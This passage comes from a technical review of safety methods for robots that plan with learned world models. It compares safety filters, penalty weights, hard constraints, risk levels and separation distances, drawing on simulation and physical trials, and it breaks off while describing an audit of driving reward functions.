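In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one. Seo and colleagues ran each filter from 1,000 starting positions.

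| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe with expected randomness included in u | 54% | 18% | 28% |

Seo and colleagues tested their safety filter, UNISafe, on a physical robot arm playing Jenga by replaying 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower. UNISafe reduced failures more than a filter for known failures did. The researchers acknowledge that a familiar prediction can still be wrong and that the complete filter has no formal safety guarantee.

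### Whether latent distance tracks real progress

The task cost has errors of its own, which affect how much danger the planner accepts. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, tested whether plans that end closer to the goal in latent distance also end closer in reality. For each of 30 start-goal pairs in a block-pushing task, they ranked 64 random plans by both distances. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.28, compared with about 0.5 in two simpler tasks.

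In a separate test on the block-pushing task, the correlation fell as the search narrowed, from 0.40 among CEM's initial random plans to 0.23 halfway through and 0.04 among the final 30 plans.

Suppose the encoder stretches real distances by a factor between m and L, and prediction error changes a latent distance by at most e. The planner is certain to rank a plan that ends at real distance c₁ from the goal ahead of one that ends at c₂ only if m × c₂ exceeds L × c₁ + 2e. With m = 1, L = 1.5 and e = 0.5, a plan that ends 2 units from the goal is certain to beat only plans that end more than 4 units away. Late in a search, the remaining candidates' distances from the goal usually differ by much less than that.

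Training the encoder so that small networks could recover the robot's actions from the encoder's codes raised the correlation for random plans to 0.41. After one pass through the training data, success rose from 49% to 93%. The correlation among the final plans stayed near zero, so a robot can succeed without ranking its best candidates correctly. Each result comes from a single training run in simulation.

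This means that small differences in latent distance late in the search are mostly noise. If the safety weight λ is low, that noise can outweigh a real difference in danger. A designer could choose among the final candidates by danger cost with little loss in task performance, provided the danger estimates are more reliable than the distances.

### Robots that stop or avoid looking

One objection to all these methods is that a robot that avoids uncertainty may also avoid places where it could learn, or stop altogether. The block-pulling runs that timed out and the robots that got stuck between CoSMO's clearances are examples.

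Suppose a 10 m route passes through a doorway, and there is a 20% chance that a child is behind it, with a danger of 20. A detour is 15 m long and has no danger. At λ = 1, the doorway route costs 14 on average, but a planner that uses the CVaR of the worst 20% of outcomes scores it at 30 and takes the detour. If the robot could first travel an extra 1 m to look through the doorway, the total cost would be 11 when the way is clear and 16 when it is not, or 12 on average. Looking first has the lowest average cost, but a planner that scores fixed sequences of actions counts the extra 1 m and not the benefit, because none of those sequences changes in response to what the robot sees.

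Sundarsingh and colleagues address the objection by adding a separate exploration mode. When the cautious labels leave no path to the goal, the robot moves to get a better view of the uncertain cells while keeping the same clearances. Exploration made up 19% of the path at the 95% target and 11% at the 85% target. The guarantee assumes that exploration eventually resolves enough uncertainty. If it does not, they suggest lowering the target to the highest level at which a path exists. This keeps the robot moving but increases the risk.

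Mollaei Khass and colleagues use a controller that has the robot improve its map as it travels. One constraint maintains clearance from obstacles, and a second requires observations that would sharpen the map along the robot's expected route. The controller can relax the second constraint for a penalty, but it can never relax the first. In a simulated home, the robot reached its goal in 74 seconds with the second constraint and 103 seconds without it. The paths were about equally long, but the robot drove faster with the better map.

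Arnez and Gomez-Villa (2026), in *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy*, derive a term for latent planners that rewards expected information. They also identify a reward for covering new states, which no current planner of this kind computes. The paper is theoretical and leaves testing to later work. Designers who estimate information from disagreement among networks would be rewarding the same disagreement that an uncertainty penalty discourages. In a single weighted sum, the two terms would partly cancel, and the robot might enter an area because it is unfamiliar. Keeping safety as a hard constraint, as Mollaei Khass and colleagues do, lets the robot seek information only where its current clearance estimates allow it to go.

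## Simulation experiments on weights, margins and constraints

A wider safety margin covers larger prediction errors but leaves the robot less room to reach its goal. The best width depends on how wrong the model is and how crowded the room is, so researchers can't derive it from theory alone. Instead, they run planners in simulation with different margins, constraints and weights, and compare the numbers of accidents and completed tasks.

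### A margin that first helps and then harms

Younger varied the margin of a planner whose search limits how fast the robot may approach a hazard. The tests used two navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated tasks for safe control. In PointGoal1, a small robot drives to a goal among eight round hazards, each 0.2 m in radius, in a 3 m square. PointGoal2 has a 4 m square with ten hazards and ten vases that the robot must not touch. The robot earns 1 each time it reaches the goal, which then moves, plus 1 for each metre it gets closer. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps but ends at the first violation.

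Younger ran 30 episodes at each margin. On PointGoal1, widening the margin from zero to 0.5 m cut the share of episodes with a violation from 57% to 7%. The average return peaked at 1.9 with a margin of 0.1 m and fell to 0.6 at 0.5 m. Reaching a single goal is worth more than 1, so the robot probably reached none in many of its safe episodes. On PointGoal2, the violation rate fell from 37% with no margin to 13% at 0.1 and 0.2 m, then rose to 43% at 0.5 m, where the average return was negative.

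The widest margin may have backfired because it left the robot too little free space. On PointGoal2, a margin of 0.5 m puts a forbidden disc of radius 0.7 m around each hazard and 0.8 m around each vase. Before subtracting overlaps, these discs cover about 35 m² in a 16 m² square, compared with about 8 m² at a margin of 0.1 m. At 0.5 m, the robot often has no plan that satisfies the constraint, so the planner adds a hinge penalty for the violation and picks the best plan it can find.

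That penalty does not jump when the robot reaches the hazard. By Younger's formula, with a margin of 0.5 m, a step that takes the robot from 0.4 m to 0.2 m from a hazard violates the constraint by 0.205, and a step from 0.2 m into contact violates it by 0.215. Once every plan breaks the constraint, the planner therefore penalizes contact only slightly more than another intrusion into the margin.

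The planner also records each step at which its chosen plan still breaks the constraint. As the margin widened, the share of such steps rose from 0% to 26% on PointGoal2 and from 1% to 12% on PointGoal1. This fits the geometric explanation, though it shows only that infeasible plans and violations became more common together. Both sampling planners in the study produced the same curves, so the search method was not the cause.

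With 30 episodes, these rates are rough. The 7% on PointGoal1 represents two episodes, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 21%. Younger tested these margins on six world models, all trained for planning ten steps ahead. On five of them, the planner had its fewest violations at a margin of 0.1 or 0.2 m, so the steady improvement on PointGoal1 was the exception.

With a margin of at least 0.1 m, between 93% and 98% of each planner's violations followed a plan that had failed the constraint in the model. A violation occurred within ten steps after about 1 in 30 plans that failed, compared with about 1 in 2,000 plans that passed. The model's predictions were therefore good enough to flag most violations in advance, but the robot had no other action to fall back on. Younger suggests using these failures to trigger a separate fallback controller.

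### Constraints and sampling with equal computing time

Younger also tested whether a constraint inside the search works better than sampling many plans and ranking the unsafe ones last. The constrained planner starts from a plan found by a small MPPI search. It replaces the world model with a linear approximation around that plan, solves the resulting convex problem, and repeats this up to 40 times. Younger gave MPPI and CEM the same computing time as the constrained planner, enough for 65,536 sequences per round, or 128 times as many as in the starting search.

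In the main comparison, the constrained planner violated the constraints in 21% of episodes and each sampling planner in 25%. This does not establish that the constrained planner is safer, because the 95% interval for its difference from MPPI runs from 9 percentage points fewer violations to 1.5 points more, and the comparison used only two of the six ten-step models. Over all six, the constrained planner's violation rate was 0.1 points lower than MPPI's and 0.7 points higher than CEM's.

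The sampled starting plan mattered far more. Without it, the constrained planner failed in 58% of episodes, because it can only improve the plan it starts from and may end with a poor one.

With a longer prediction horizon of 20 steps, the planners differed in return but not in safety. The constrained planner earned 0.65 more than MPPI and 0.93 more than CEM. However, CEM earned 2.58 when it searched only 512 sequences per round, compared with 1.41 in its larger search and 2.34 for the constrained planner. This resembles Tian and colleagues' finding that longer searches can exploit a model's mistakes, but 30 episodes on one trained model cannot establish that cause here.

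The constrained planner took between 0.4 and 0.7 seconds per decision with a ten-step horizon, and between 2.2 and 3.6 seconds with longer ones.

### A weighted score that cannot override a hard check

A designer can also use both a weight and a constraint. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, describe a robot that considers 16 candidate action sequences at a time. A world model predicts the outcome of each up to two seconds ahead, and a second network estimates its progress and risks. Each candidate then gets a score, and lower is better:

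score = −λₚ × progress + λ꜀ × collision + λₛ × sticking + λ_f × failure + λᵤ × uncertainty + λₑ × control effort

The collision, sticking and failure terms are probabilities. Zhong and colleagues chose the weights on held-out data, including 0.5 for collision and 0.3 for uncertainty, and kept them fixed.

Each candidate must then pass eight tests with no learned parts before the robot may execute it. The tests check for collisions with mapped obstacles, joint limits, speed, stability, slopes, self-collision, forbidden areas, and whether the robot can still brake safely afterwards. The robot executes the passing candidate with the lowest score. If none passes, the robot stops, then tries backing up, then searches a larger set of candidates, and finally asks a person for help.

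Zhong and colleagues argue that no finite penalty can replace the hard check, because the model may assign a low risk to a dangerous action. Suppose it predicts a 1% chance of collision for an action that will certainly hit a cabinet, and 5% for a safe one. The collision term is then lower for the dangerous action at every positive λ꜀, and increasing λ꜀ widens the gap.

The experiments tested the parts separately on LIBERO-Long, a set of ten simulated manipulation tasks, with 600 episodes per configuration. The last column of the table gives the rate at which the robot used a fallback, and the other columns give the percentage of episodes with each outcome.

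| Configuration | Success | Collision | Stuck | Human help | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate, no check | 54 | 18 | 12 | 21 | 0 |
| Hard check only | 55 | 4 | 17 | 15 | 11 |
| Weighted score only | 59 | 9 | 10 | 16 | 0 |
| Score and check | 62 | 3 | 9 | 12 | 8 |
| Random candidate, with check | 31 | 7 | 22 | 29 | 12 |

The combination succeeded 7 percentage points more often than the check alone, which chance would rarely produce (p ≈ 0.014). Its 3-point advantage over the score alone could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.29), as Zhong and colleagues acknowledge. The check's benefit is clearer for collisions, which fell from 54 episodes to 18 when it was added to the score. On its own, the check left the robot stuck more often. Adding the score reversed that by helping the robot find candidates that were both permitted and useful.

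Collisions occurred in 3% of episodes even though every executed action had passed the check. The check tests actions against a map and a model of the robot, so it cannot rule out collisions involving anything the map or model leaves out.

Zhong and colleagues also tested whether the predicted probabilities were *calibrated*, meaning that, for example, actions given a 70% chance of collision collide about 70% of the time. An extra term in training cut the average gap between predicted and actual rates from 14 percentage points to 4. It hardly changed how well the network ranked risky actions above safe ones. Given one action that collides and one that does not, the network rated the colliding one riskier 88% of the time with the term and 87% without it.

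Calibration matters for a weighted score because an error in the collision probability has the same effect as an error in its weight. If the network doubles every collision probability, the planner behaves as if the designer had doubled λ꜀. But in the closed-loop test, removing the calibration term lowered the success rate by only 2 points, which is within the noise for 600 episodes.

The missed-collision rate that Zhong and colleagues report is hard to interpret. Their network missed 14% of collisions, using a threshold chosen to catch 90% of them in validation data. Random scores missed 88% under the same procedure. But if a threshold catches 90% of collisions in validation data when the scores are random, it should miss only about 10% in similar test data.

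The three authors work for Guangdong Bifang Intelligent Control Technology, a robotics company, but did not test a physical robot. They timed the software on a computer meant for robots, where a full decision took 590 milliseconds and the hard check took 14 milliseconds. They therefore designed the robot to run the check in every control cycle and to use the scores as they become available.

### Penalties and shields in simulated parking

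Kim and colleagues compared a safety penalty with JEPA-Shield, their hard safety check, on simulated parking. A vehicle had to use overhead images to park among others without hitting anything or leaving the area. A tractor with a trailer also had to avoid jackknifing, or folding too sharply at the hitch. For the penalty method, they trained a network to predict clearance from the world model's codes and added a large cost to any plan with a negative predicted clearance.

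JEPA-Shield tests each plan one block of actions at a time. It keeps blocks for as long as the vehicle could still brake to a stop afterwards without breaking a constraint, and replaces the rest of the plan with braking. Each test allows for the prediction errors measured on 1,000 held-out trajectories. For example, if the predicted hitch angle is slightly wrong, the end of the trailer could hit a neighbouring vehicle, so the shield checks every trailer position within the error range.

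The table gives the percentage of successful episodes, with 96 episodes per task.

| Method | Car | Tractor and trailer | Car in photorealistic scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance penalty | 29.2 | 35.4 | 57.3 |
| JEPA-Shield with the shield removed | 75.0 | 60.4 | 84.4 |
| Shield with no allowance for error | 78.1 | 72.9 | 97.9 |
| Full JEPA-Shield | 84.4 | 82.3 | 99.0 |

The penalty method was unsafe in 36.5%, 41.7% and 12.5% of episodes on the three tasks. The full shield had no violations in its 288 episodes, which is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 1%.

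Penalties might still work, since Kim and colleagues used one penalty weight throughout and a different weight might have done better. The penalty method also relied on a less successful planner, since JEPA-Shield parked more often even without its shield. Comparing the same planner with and without the shield is a fairer test. With the trailer, adding the shield cut unsafe episodes from 34.4% to zero and raised success by 22 points. Both improved because a vehicle that jackknifes cannot finish parking.

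The formal guarantee is narrower than the test results. It gives a 95% chance that a plan meets its constraints if the vehicle carries out the plan without replanning. It covers errors in predicted motion but not in obstacle detection, and it holds only if the chosen plans resemble the recorded expert driving used for calibration.

A hard cut-off has less of an advantage when it relies on a learned estimate. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of using a network's prediction of future danger cost. The hard version removes actions predicted to exceed the remaining safety budget. The soft version makes them less likely, so an action predicted to exceed the budget by 2 units keeps 14% of its weight. The two performed similarly in most of the five test environments. Kwon and colleagues prefer the soft version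 because a small prediction error can push an action across a hard threshold. Most of the soft version's violations occurred at budgets near zero, where even a small cost exceeds the budget.

### Weights and thresholds that adjust during training

Designers can also let the safety weight change as the robot learns, like the multiplier in the earlier example that rises after each trip past the stove. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to planning with world models. Its planner first counts how many sampled plans have a predicted danger cost below a limit. If too few do, it ranks all the plans by danger alone. Otherwise, it ranks the safe ones by reward minus λ times danger. The weight λ rises when the robot's measured danger cost exceeds the limit.

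Huang and colleagues wanted no violations but set the limit to 2 per episode for tasks with camera images. The learned cost model predicts a small positive danger even in a completely safe state, so with a limit of zero the planner might reject every plan.

A second version of SafeDreamer trains a policy on the world model's predictions instead of searching before each action. On five image-based tasks, it earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier method with a world model, and its danger cost was 94.3% lower. How much reward it lost relative to DreamerV3, which does not account for danger, varied by task. In a simulated Formula One task, its reward was 21% lower, and the danger cost fell from 56.4 to 0.4. In a car-racing task where skidding counted as danger, its reward was less than 2% lower, and the danger cost fell from 580 to 0.04.

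Fixed limits on predicted danger are hard to set. In *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) tried limits from 1 to 25 on the long-run danger their model predicted. Low limits stopped the robot from exploring, so it learned little, and higher limits sharply increased violations. Limits on predicted danger over only the next three steps had to be extremely small, because allowing one violation in every three steps permits about 70 in 200 steps.

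Their method, SPOWL, replaces the fixed limit with a comparison to a policy trained to be safe. The planner accepts a plan only if its predicted reward is at least the average, and its predicted danger at most the average, for the policy's plans. If those averages are 5 for reward and 0.4 for danger, a plan with reward 6 and danger 0.3 qualifies, but one with reward 9 and danger 0.5 does not. No one therefore has to specify how much reward justifies a given amount of danger. However, the limit on danger depends on how safe the policy is, and Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge that violations can occur early in training.

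The experiments compared SPOWL with SafeDreamer and with TD-MPC2, a planner that ignores safety costs. Each cell gives the average reward, followed by the average safety cost.

| Task | TD-MPC2 | SafeDreamer | SPOWL |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 27.5 / 52.3 | 12.0 / 10.3 | 26.9 / 1.5 |
| PointGoal2 | 27.4 / 179.0 | 5.2 / 0 | 13.7 / 4.8 |
| Four-legged "Ant" robot | 61.0 / 70.9 | 0.2 / 0 | 38.9 / 2.0 |

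SPOWL earned 2% less reward than TD-MPC2 on PointGoal1 but only half as much on PointGoal2, where the hazards are denser. SafeDreamer could not start learning on the Ant task, because it requires episodes longer than 16 steps and the Ant's can end sooner, so its zero danger cost there is not a success. The comparison may also understate SafeDreamer's performance in general, since Latyshev and colleagues ran it on sensor readings, whereas Huang and colleagues mainly tested it on images.

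Tightening the cost limit did not make PPO-Lagrangian, an older learning method, safer on a box-pushing task. Lowering the limit from 25 to 2 reduced its reward from 4.4 to 1.5, while its average danger cost rose from 24.2 to 33.5. The results varied widely between runs, so the rise in danger cost may be due to chance.

Two studies examine the penalty weight more directly. *OSIL* (2026), which trains policies from recorded behaviour, compares fixed penalty coefficients with one that adapts. The adaptive version was sensitive to its own settings but consistently learned safer policies. The planner in *SIT-LMPC* (2026) draws many random combinations of penalty weights while the robot is moving, solves the planning problem for each, and identifies those that give feasible paths. This is meant to avoid the excessive caution that a very large constant penalty can cause.

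### What the simulator already knows

These experiments mostly test the weight and the model's predictions, because the simulator defines the hazards. Younger's robot measures its distance to the nearest hazard directly. Kim and colleagues train their obstacle detector on labels from the simulator, and Zhong and colleagues take collision labels from simulated contacts. A robot that carries water over a laptop would pass all of these tests, since none includes spills as a hazard.

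The simulator's designers also decide what happens after a collision. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), a robot arm can pass through a pillar and still reach its goal, with a penalty of 0.2 for each step inside. The study uses this rule because a baseline policy collided in every episode when collisions ended the run. But Younger's episodes end at first contact, which also cuts off further reward. The 1.9 return of Younger's planner on PointGoal1 therefore cannot be compared with SPOWL's 26.9 on the same task.

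The number of trained models matters as much as the number of episodes. Younger trained one model for each setting, so differences between settings may partly reflect chance variation in training. Running more episodes on the same models would not remove that uncertainty.

### Measuring safety and task performance together

*Dual-Quadruped Collaborative Transportation in Narrow Environments via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that with a large safety penalty, robots may wander near their starting point instead of going through a gate. Because a robot that never moves rarely collides, the study counts the runs in which the robots both avoid collisions and reach the target in time.

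The definition of a collision rate can also reward delay. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) defines the rate as the number of collisions divided by the number of time steps, averaged over episodes. A robot that hits a vase once in 100 steps has a rate of 1%. If it then stands still for another 900 steps, its rate falls to 0.1%, although the damage is the same. The survey adds that the measure treats all collisions equally, however severe they are.

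Kim and colleagues avoid part of this problem by sorting every episode into success, unsafe or safe failure. With the full shield on the trailer task, 82.3% of episodes succeeded, 0% were unsafe, and in the other 17.7% the vehicle stayed safe but did not park. Zhong and colleagues also report the rates of fallback and human help, which distinguish a robot that finishes safely from one that keeps stopping. In their table, choosing at random among candidates that passed the hard check led to fewer collisions than using the weighted score alone (7% against 9%), but only about half the success rate.

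The most informative comparisons hold safety fixed and measure task performance, or the reverse. In a simulated traffic scenario, *DR2-MPPI* (2026) compares two risk-aware versions of MPPI. With no extra allowance for error, they collided in 52 and 67 of 100 runs. With the same effective safety distance of 1.88 m, neither collided, but the new version had an average task cost of 7.29 in successful runs, compared with 9.95 for the older one.

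Testing only one setting can also hide a trade-off. *Stochastic Neural Signed Swept Volume for Real-time Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) tests a planner that predicts the space a moving robot will pass through and adds a buffer based on the prediction's uncertainty. A buffer of one standard deviation gave the highest success rate. A larger buffer eliminated the remaining collisions at all three noise levels tested, but lowered the success rate and lengthened the paths.

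## Trials on physical robots

In a simulator, a designer can look up whether a cup has tipped over, but a physical robot has to detect a spill from camera images, and its world model has to predict the spill early enough for the robot to prevent it. Physical trials therefore test the danger measure and the world model as well as the weight, threshold or distance the designer chose.

### Filters that prevent spills

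Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, introduced *latent safety filters*, the design that UNISafe extends. People first label images of failures, such as candy lying on a table beside an open bag. From these labels, a network learns a score ℓ(z) for each latent code z, positive for safe states and negative for failures. A second network learns a value V(z), the lowest score the robot will encounter from z onwards if it acts as safely as possible:

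V(z) = min( ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′) )

Here z′ is the code that the world model predicts after action a. The value of a state is its own score or the best value the robot can reach next, whichever is lower. A negative value means failure is unavoidable, so the viable states are those with non-negative values, as far as the world model can predict.

Suppose a bag of candy held level scores 0.8. Lifting it slowly leads to a state that scores 0.7, and the robot can stay there, so the value after the slow lift is 0.7. Yanking it leads to a state that scores 0.5, because the candy is sliding but still inside. Every action from there ends in a spill that scores −1, so the value after the yank is −1.

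The robot takes the task policy's action if the predicted next value is above a threshold ε. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest value. In theory ε can be zero, but Nakamura and colleagues used 0.3 on the physical robot to allow for numerical errors and delays. A positive threshold also offsets the discounting in their training method, which gives less weight to distant failures. With a discount of 10% per step and a score of 0.5 until the spill, a state from which a spill is unavoidable has a value just above zero 11 steps before it happens, so a threshold of zero would miss it. A threshold of 0.3 would detect such states up to 19 steps before the spill.

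They trained the world model on 1,300 recordings of a robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. In 1,000 of these the arm moved at random, in 150 it lifted the bag safely, and in 150 it spilled candy. They then tested the filter on a policy that had learned to lift the bag by its closed end. The demonstrators had sealed the opening from the inside, so the policy's demonstrations included no spills.

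The arm spilled candy in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in four with it, a difference that chance would produce only about 3% of the time. Three of those four spills were a single Skittle, and the fourth was 24% of the bag. The filter did not hinder a better policy, which dropped one Skittle in 15 runs with the filter and one in 15 without it.

The same filter prevented spills with Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth. It failed with bags of classic and peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder represented the new bags as similar to the Skittles bags, but that the world model had not learned how they move.

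### Failures that the user specifies with an image

Nakamura and colleagues' method requires retraining the value network for each new kind of failure. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the user specify the failure with an image, such as one showing chocolates in a part of the table that should stay clear. The score ℓ now falls as the robot's current code becomes more similar to the code of this image. During training, any image in the world model's data can serve as the failure, so the value network learns to take the failure as an input.

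Raw similarity between codes worked poorly, so a small extra network learns to make similarity reflect the distance between objects. In a simulated driving task, the filter misclassified 48% of unsafe states as safe without this network and 8% with it.

Conformal prediction sets the threshold from pairs of images that count as the same failure, so the user can specify caution in physical units even though latent codes have none. In the driving task, Agrawal and colleagues calibrated the filter for distances of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 m, and the car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 m respectively. The guarantee covers the similarity score but not the learned value. When the car started from a point where it could stay safe, it did so between 88% and 92% of the time.

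On a physical arm that swept chocolates with a brush, researchers replayed 30 recorded sweeps towards various forbidden regions. The adaptable filter succeeded more often than a set of three fixed filters, each trained for one region. In another test, the user's image showed a region between two of the trained ones, and only the adaptable filter flagged the sweep as unsafe.

They also replayed 15 sweeps at each of two thresholds, calibrated to miss at most 10% or 1% of failures. The chocolates stayed out of the forbidden region at both thresholds, and stayed farther from it at the 1% threshold. These trials tested only where objects ended up. Preventing spills would require a similarity network trained to recognise them. The method also works only for failures that resemble images in the world model's data.

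### What a threshold costs the task

A filter intervenes whenever the predicted value is too low, however much that delays the task. Unlike a weighted cost, it doesn't require a weight for safety relative to the task.

Nakamura and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulated task where an arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. They tried many reward weights, including for the toppling penalty, but the resulting policy still toppled a block in 36% of 50 runs. Adding their filter reduced this to 20% and raised the success rate from 64% to 80%.

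However, results can be as sensitive to a threshold as to a weight. Another filter in the same test blocked actions when its estimate of the risk of failure exceeded a limit. Tightening the limit from 0.1 to 0.05 cut the success rate from 68% to 8%, while the share of runs with a toppled block fell only from 28% to 22%.

How much a strict threshold reduces task performance also depends on what the latent code contains. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) simulated a ball that had to reach a goal in a maze containing a block. They created 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one and dangerous in the other. A filter that used the planner's own code made the same decision in both scenes of every pair because the code did not record where the block was, so it could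 avoid the dangerous push only by refusing the safe one too.

They then trained a separate encoder on safety labels alone and calibrated both filters to let through the same share of dangerous actions. The table gives the share of safe actions each filter refused.

| Dangerous actions allowed | Filter on planner's code | Filter on separate safety code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 67% | 28% |
| 2% | 30% | 16% |
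| 20% | 4% | 4% |

When the goal was reachable, the unfiltered planner reached it in 72% of episodes. At the 2% level, this fell to 39% with the filter on the planner's code but stayed at 72% with the filter on the separate code. The ball hit a wall in 6% of episodes with the separate code, 1% with the planner's code and 37% without a filter. There were fewer contacts with the block with the separate code than with the planner's code.

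Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, tested how filters on a physical arm perform when the world model is wrong. Their filter compares each predicted code with the code of the actual image. It then searches a region around the next prediction for the lowest safety value. This region grows with the size of recent errors, so the filter becomes more cautious only when the model has been making mistakes.

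The arm had to toss a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed 20 successful and 20 failed recordings with each of four filters under three conditions, 480 runs in all. Under normal conditions, every filter prevented many of the failures. When the arm jerked suddenly, the original latent filter prevented few, while UNISafe and the new filter still prevented many. When the camera images arrived about two-thirds of a second late, the new filter prevented twice as many failures as the next best. UNISafe missed many of these failures because its networks made the same wrong prediction.

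Replayed recordings cannot show whether a robot would finish its task after an interruption, because the recorded actions do not change when the filter intervenes. In a simulation with a live policy, an arm had to place a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. When the world model was wrong, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often left the task unfinished, because it repeatedly classified the situation as unfamiliar and took over. The new filter also left more runs unfinished than under normal conditions, but it had the highest success rate.

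### Risk levels in off-road driving

Off-road robots often have a different dial, the fraction of worst outcomes over which the planner averages a cost. *STEP* (2021) estimates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the danger of each patch of ground, then assigns it the CVaR

μ + σ × φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) / (1 − α)

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve. A level of α = 0.95 averages the worst 5% of outcomes. Suppose a half-hidden patch has a mean danger of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while a clearly visible slope has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. At α = 0.05, their costs are 1.05 and 1.51, so the robot prefers the hidden patch. At α = 0.95, they are 2.03 and 1.71, so it prefers the slope.

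*STEP* uses a safety weight as well as a risk level. It multiplies a distance term by a factor λ before adding it to the danger, and it uses further weights to combine hazards such as steps, slopes and slipping. In 50 simulated runs, higher risk levels produced longer and safer paths. A legged robot using the method covered 420 m of a lava tube in 24 minutes, but this trial did not compare risk levels.

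*EVORA* (2023) compared levels of caution on physical robots. Its method predicts how well the ground will grip and plans with the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes, so a lower α is more cautious. A small car raced around an indoor track where it could take a shortcut through artificial vegetation or a longer, clear route. The study ran five races at each of three levels. At α = 0.8, the car finished every race and had the best time. At α = 1, which uses the average grip, it turned too late for the shortcut. At α = 0.6, it was slower than at 0.8. In outdoor trials with a legged robot, six per method, the best level was 0.9.

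The same races included a planner with a weighted penalty for driving through vegetation. With a low weight, the car took the shortcut and collided more often, and with a high weight, it took the detour. But this planner assumed perfect grip, which made the car turn too wide. Because the two planners used different predictions, the races do not show whether a risk level is better than a weight. In a simulation with dense vegetation, a high penalty gave the best success rate, while very cautious risk levels made the robot more likely to get stuck.

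The later *TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the risk level while a full-size all-terrain vehicle is driving, making it more cautious when it is moving fast and less cautious when it is making little progress. On a snowy 1.4 km course, the vehicle averaged 4.49 m/s with no collisions. With the risk adjustment turned off, it averaged 4.79 m/s and had two collisions. The adjustment reduced the average speed by about 6%, which added about 20 seconds over the course. With so few collisions, another run could have gone differently. The vehicle with the adjustment also drove around traffic cones, which were not in the training data, while the vehicle without it planned a path through them.

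A planner that penalizes danger per second has an incentive to speed up on rough ground, where it should slow down. If a 10 m stretch costs 1 per second, crossing it at 2 m/s costs 5, while crossing it at 10 m/s costs only 1. *Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control* (2026) removes this incentive by penalizing danger per metre, multiplying the cost at each step by the distance travelled. It also scales obstacle penalties by speed, so that a slow impact costs less than a fast one.

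### Protective distance near people

Factories use neither a weight nor a risk level to decide how close a moving robot arm may come to a person. They calculate a *protective separation distance*, and the robot must stop before the gap becomes smaller. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, moved the formulas from a separate technical specification into a mandatory annex. In simplified form, the distance is

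human speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot speed × reaction time + braking distance + measurement error

The full calculation also allows for how far a hand can reach past a sensor's boundary before the sensor detects it.

Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s while the robot moves towards the person at 1 m/s. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the robot then takes 0.3 seconds and 0.15 m to stop. The person walks 0.64 m in those 0.4 seconds, and the robot moves 0.1 m before it starts braking. With a measurement error of 0.1 m, the required separation is therefore 0.64 + 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.99 m. A slower sensor that raises the reaction time to 0.3 seconds increases the separation to 1.51 m, because the person and the robot approach each other for another 0.2 seconds. Raising the measurement error from 0.1 to 0.25 m increases the original separation to 1.14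 m. Halving the robot's speed, with the same braking force, reduces it to 0.59 m.

Slow computation increases the separation a robot needs, just as a slow sensor does. At the speeds above, a robot would need an extra 1.5 m if it waited 590 milliseconds for a full decision from Zhong and colleagues' planner before braking, but only an extra 4 cm if it waited 14 milliseconds for the hard safety check alone.

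A larger separation distance slows production when people work nearby. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a robot that stops when a person enters an inner zone, runs at full speed when the outer zone is clear, and changes speed steadily in between. If the inner zone ends at 1 m and the outer one at 2 m, a person standing 2 m away does not slow the robot. If the slower sensor pushes both boundaries out by 0.5 m, the robot runs at half speed while the person stands there, and a 60-second job takes two minutes. The study tracks where people stand, proposes new zones, and compares them with the old ones on cost, cycle time and use of space.

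Better predictions of human movement can also reduce unnecessary stops. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) criticise standard monitoring for assuming that people move at a constant speed. They use measured human acceleration to predict the smallest gap between the person and the robot as it brakes. They tested two controllers in simulation and on a physical arm. The one that adjusted the arm's speed and limited its detours had a 63% lower average path error than the other. Path error measures how far the arm strayed from its planned path, not how much work it completed.

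## What designers' chosen weights imply

Any weight on collisions also sets how often a robot may collide. Suppose a reward function for a car gives 1 point for each kilometre and subtracts 100 for each crash. A car that crashes every 200 km still scores higher than one that stays parked. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, used this reasoning to audit published reward functions for automated driving.

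### The crash rate at which driving breaks even

The audit compares three trips: the car reaches its destination, crashes halfway, or stays parked. Let G be the total reward of a trip and p the share of attempted trips that succeed. The reward function is indifferent between driving and parking when

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

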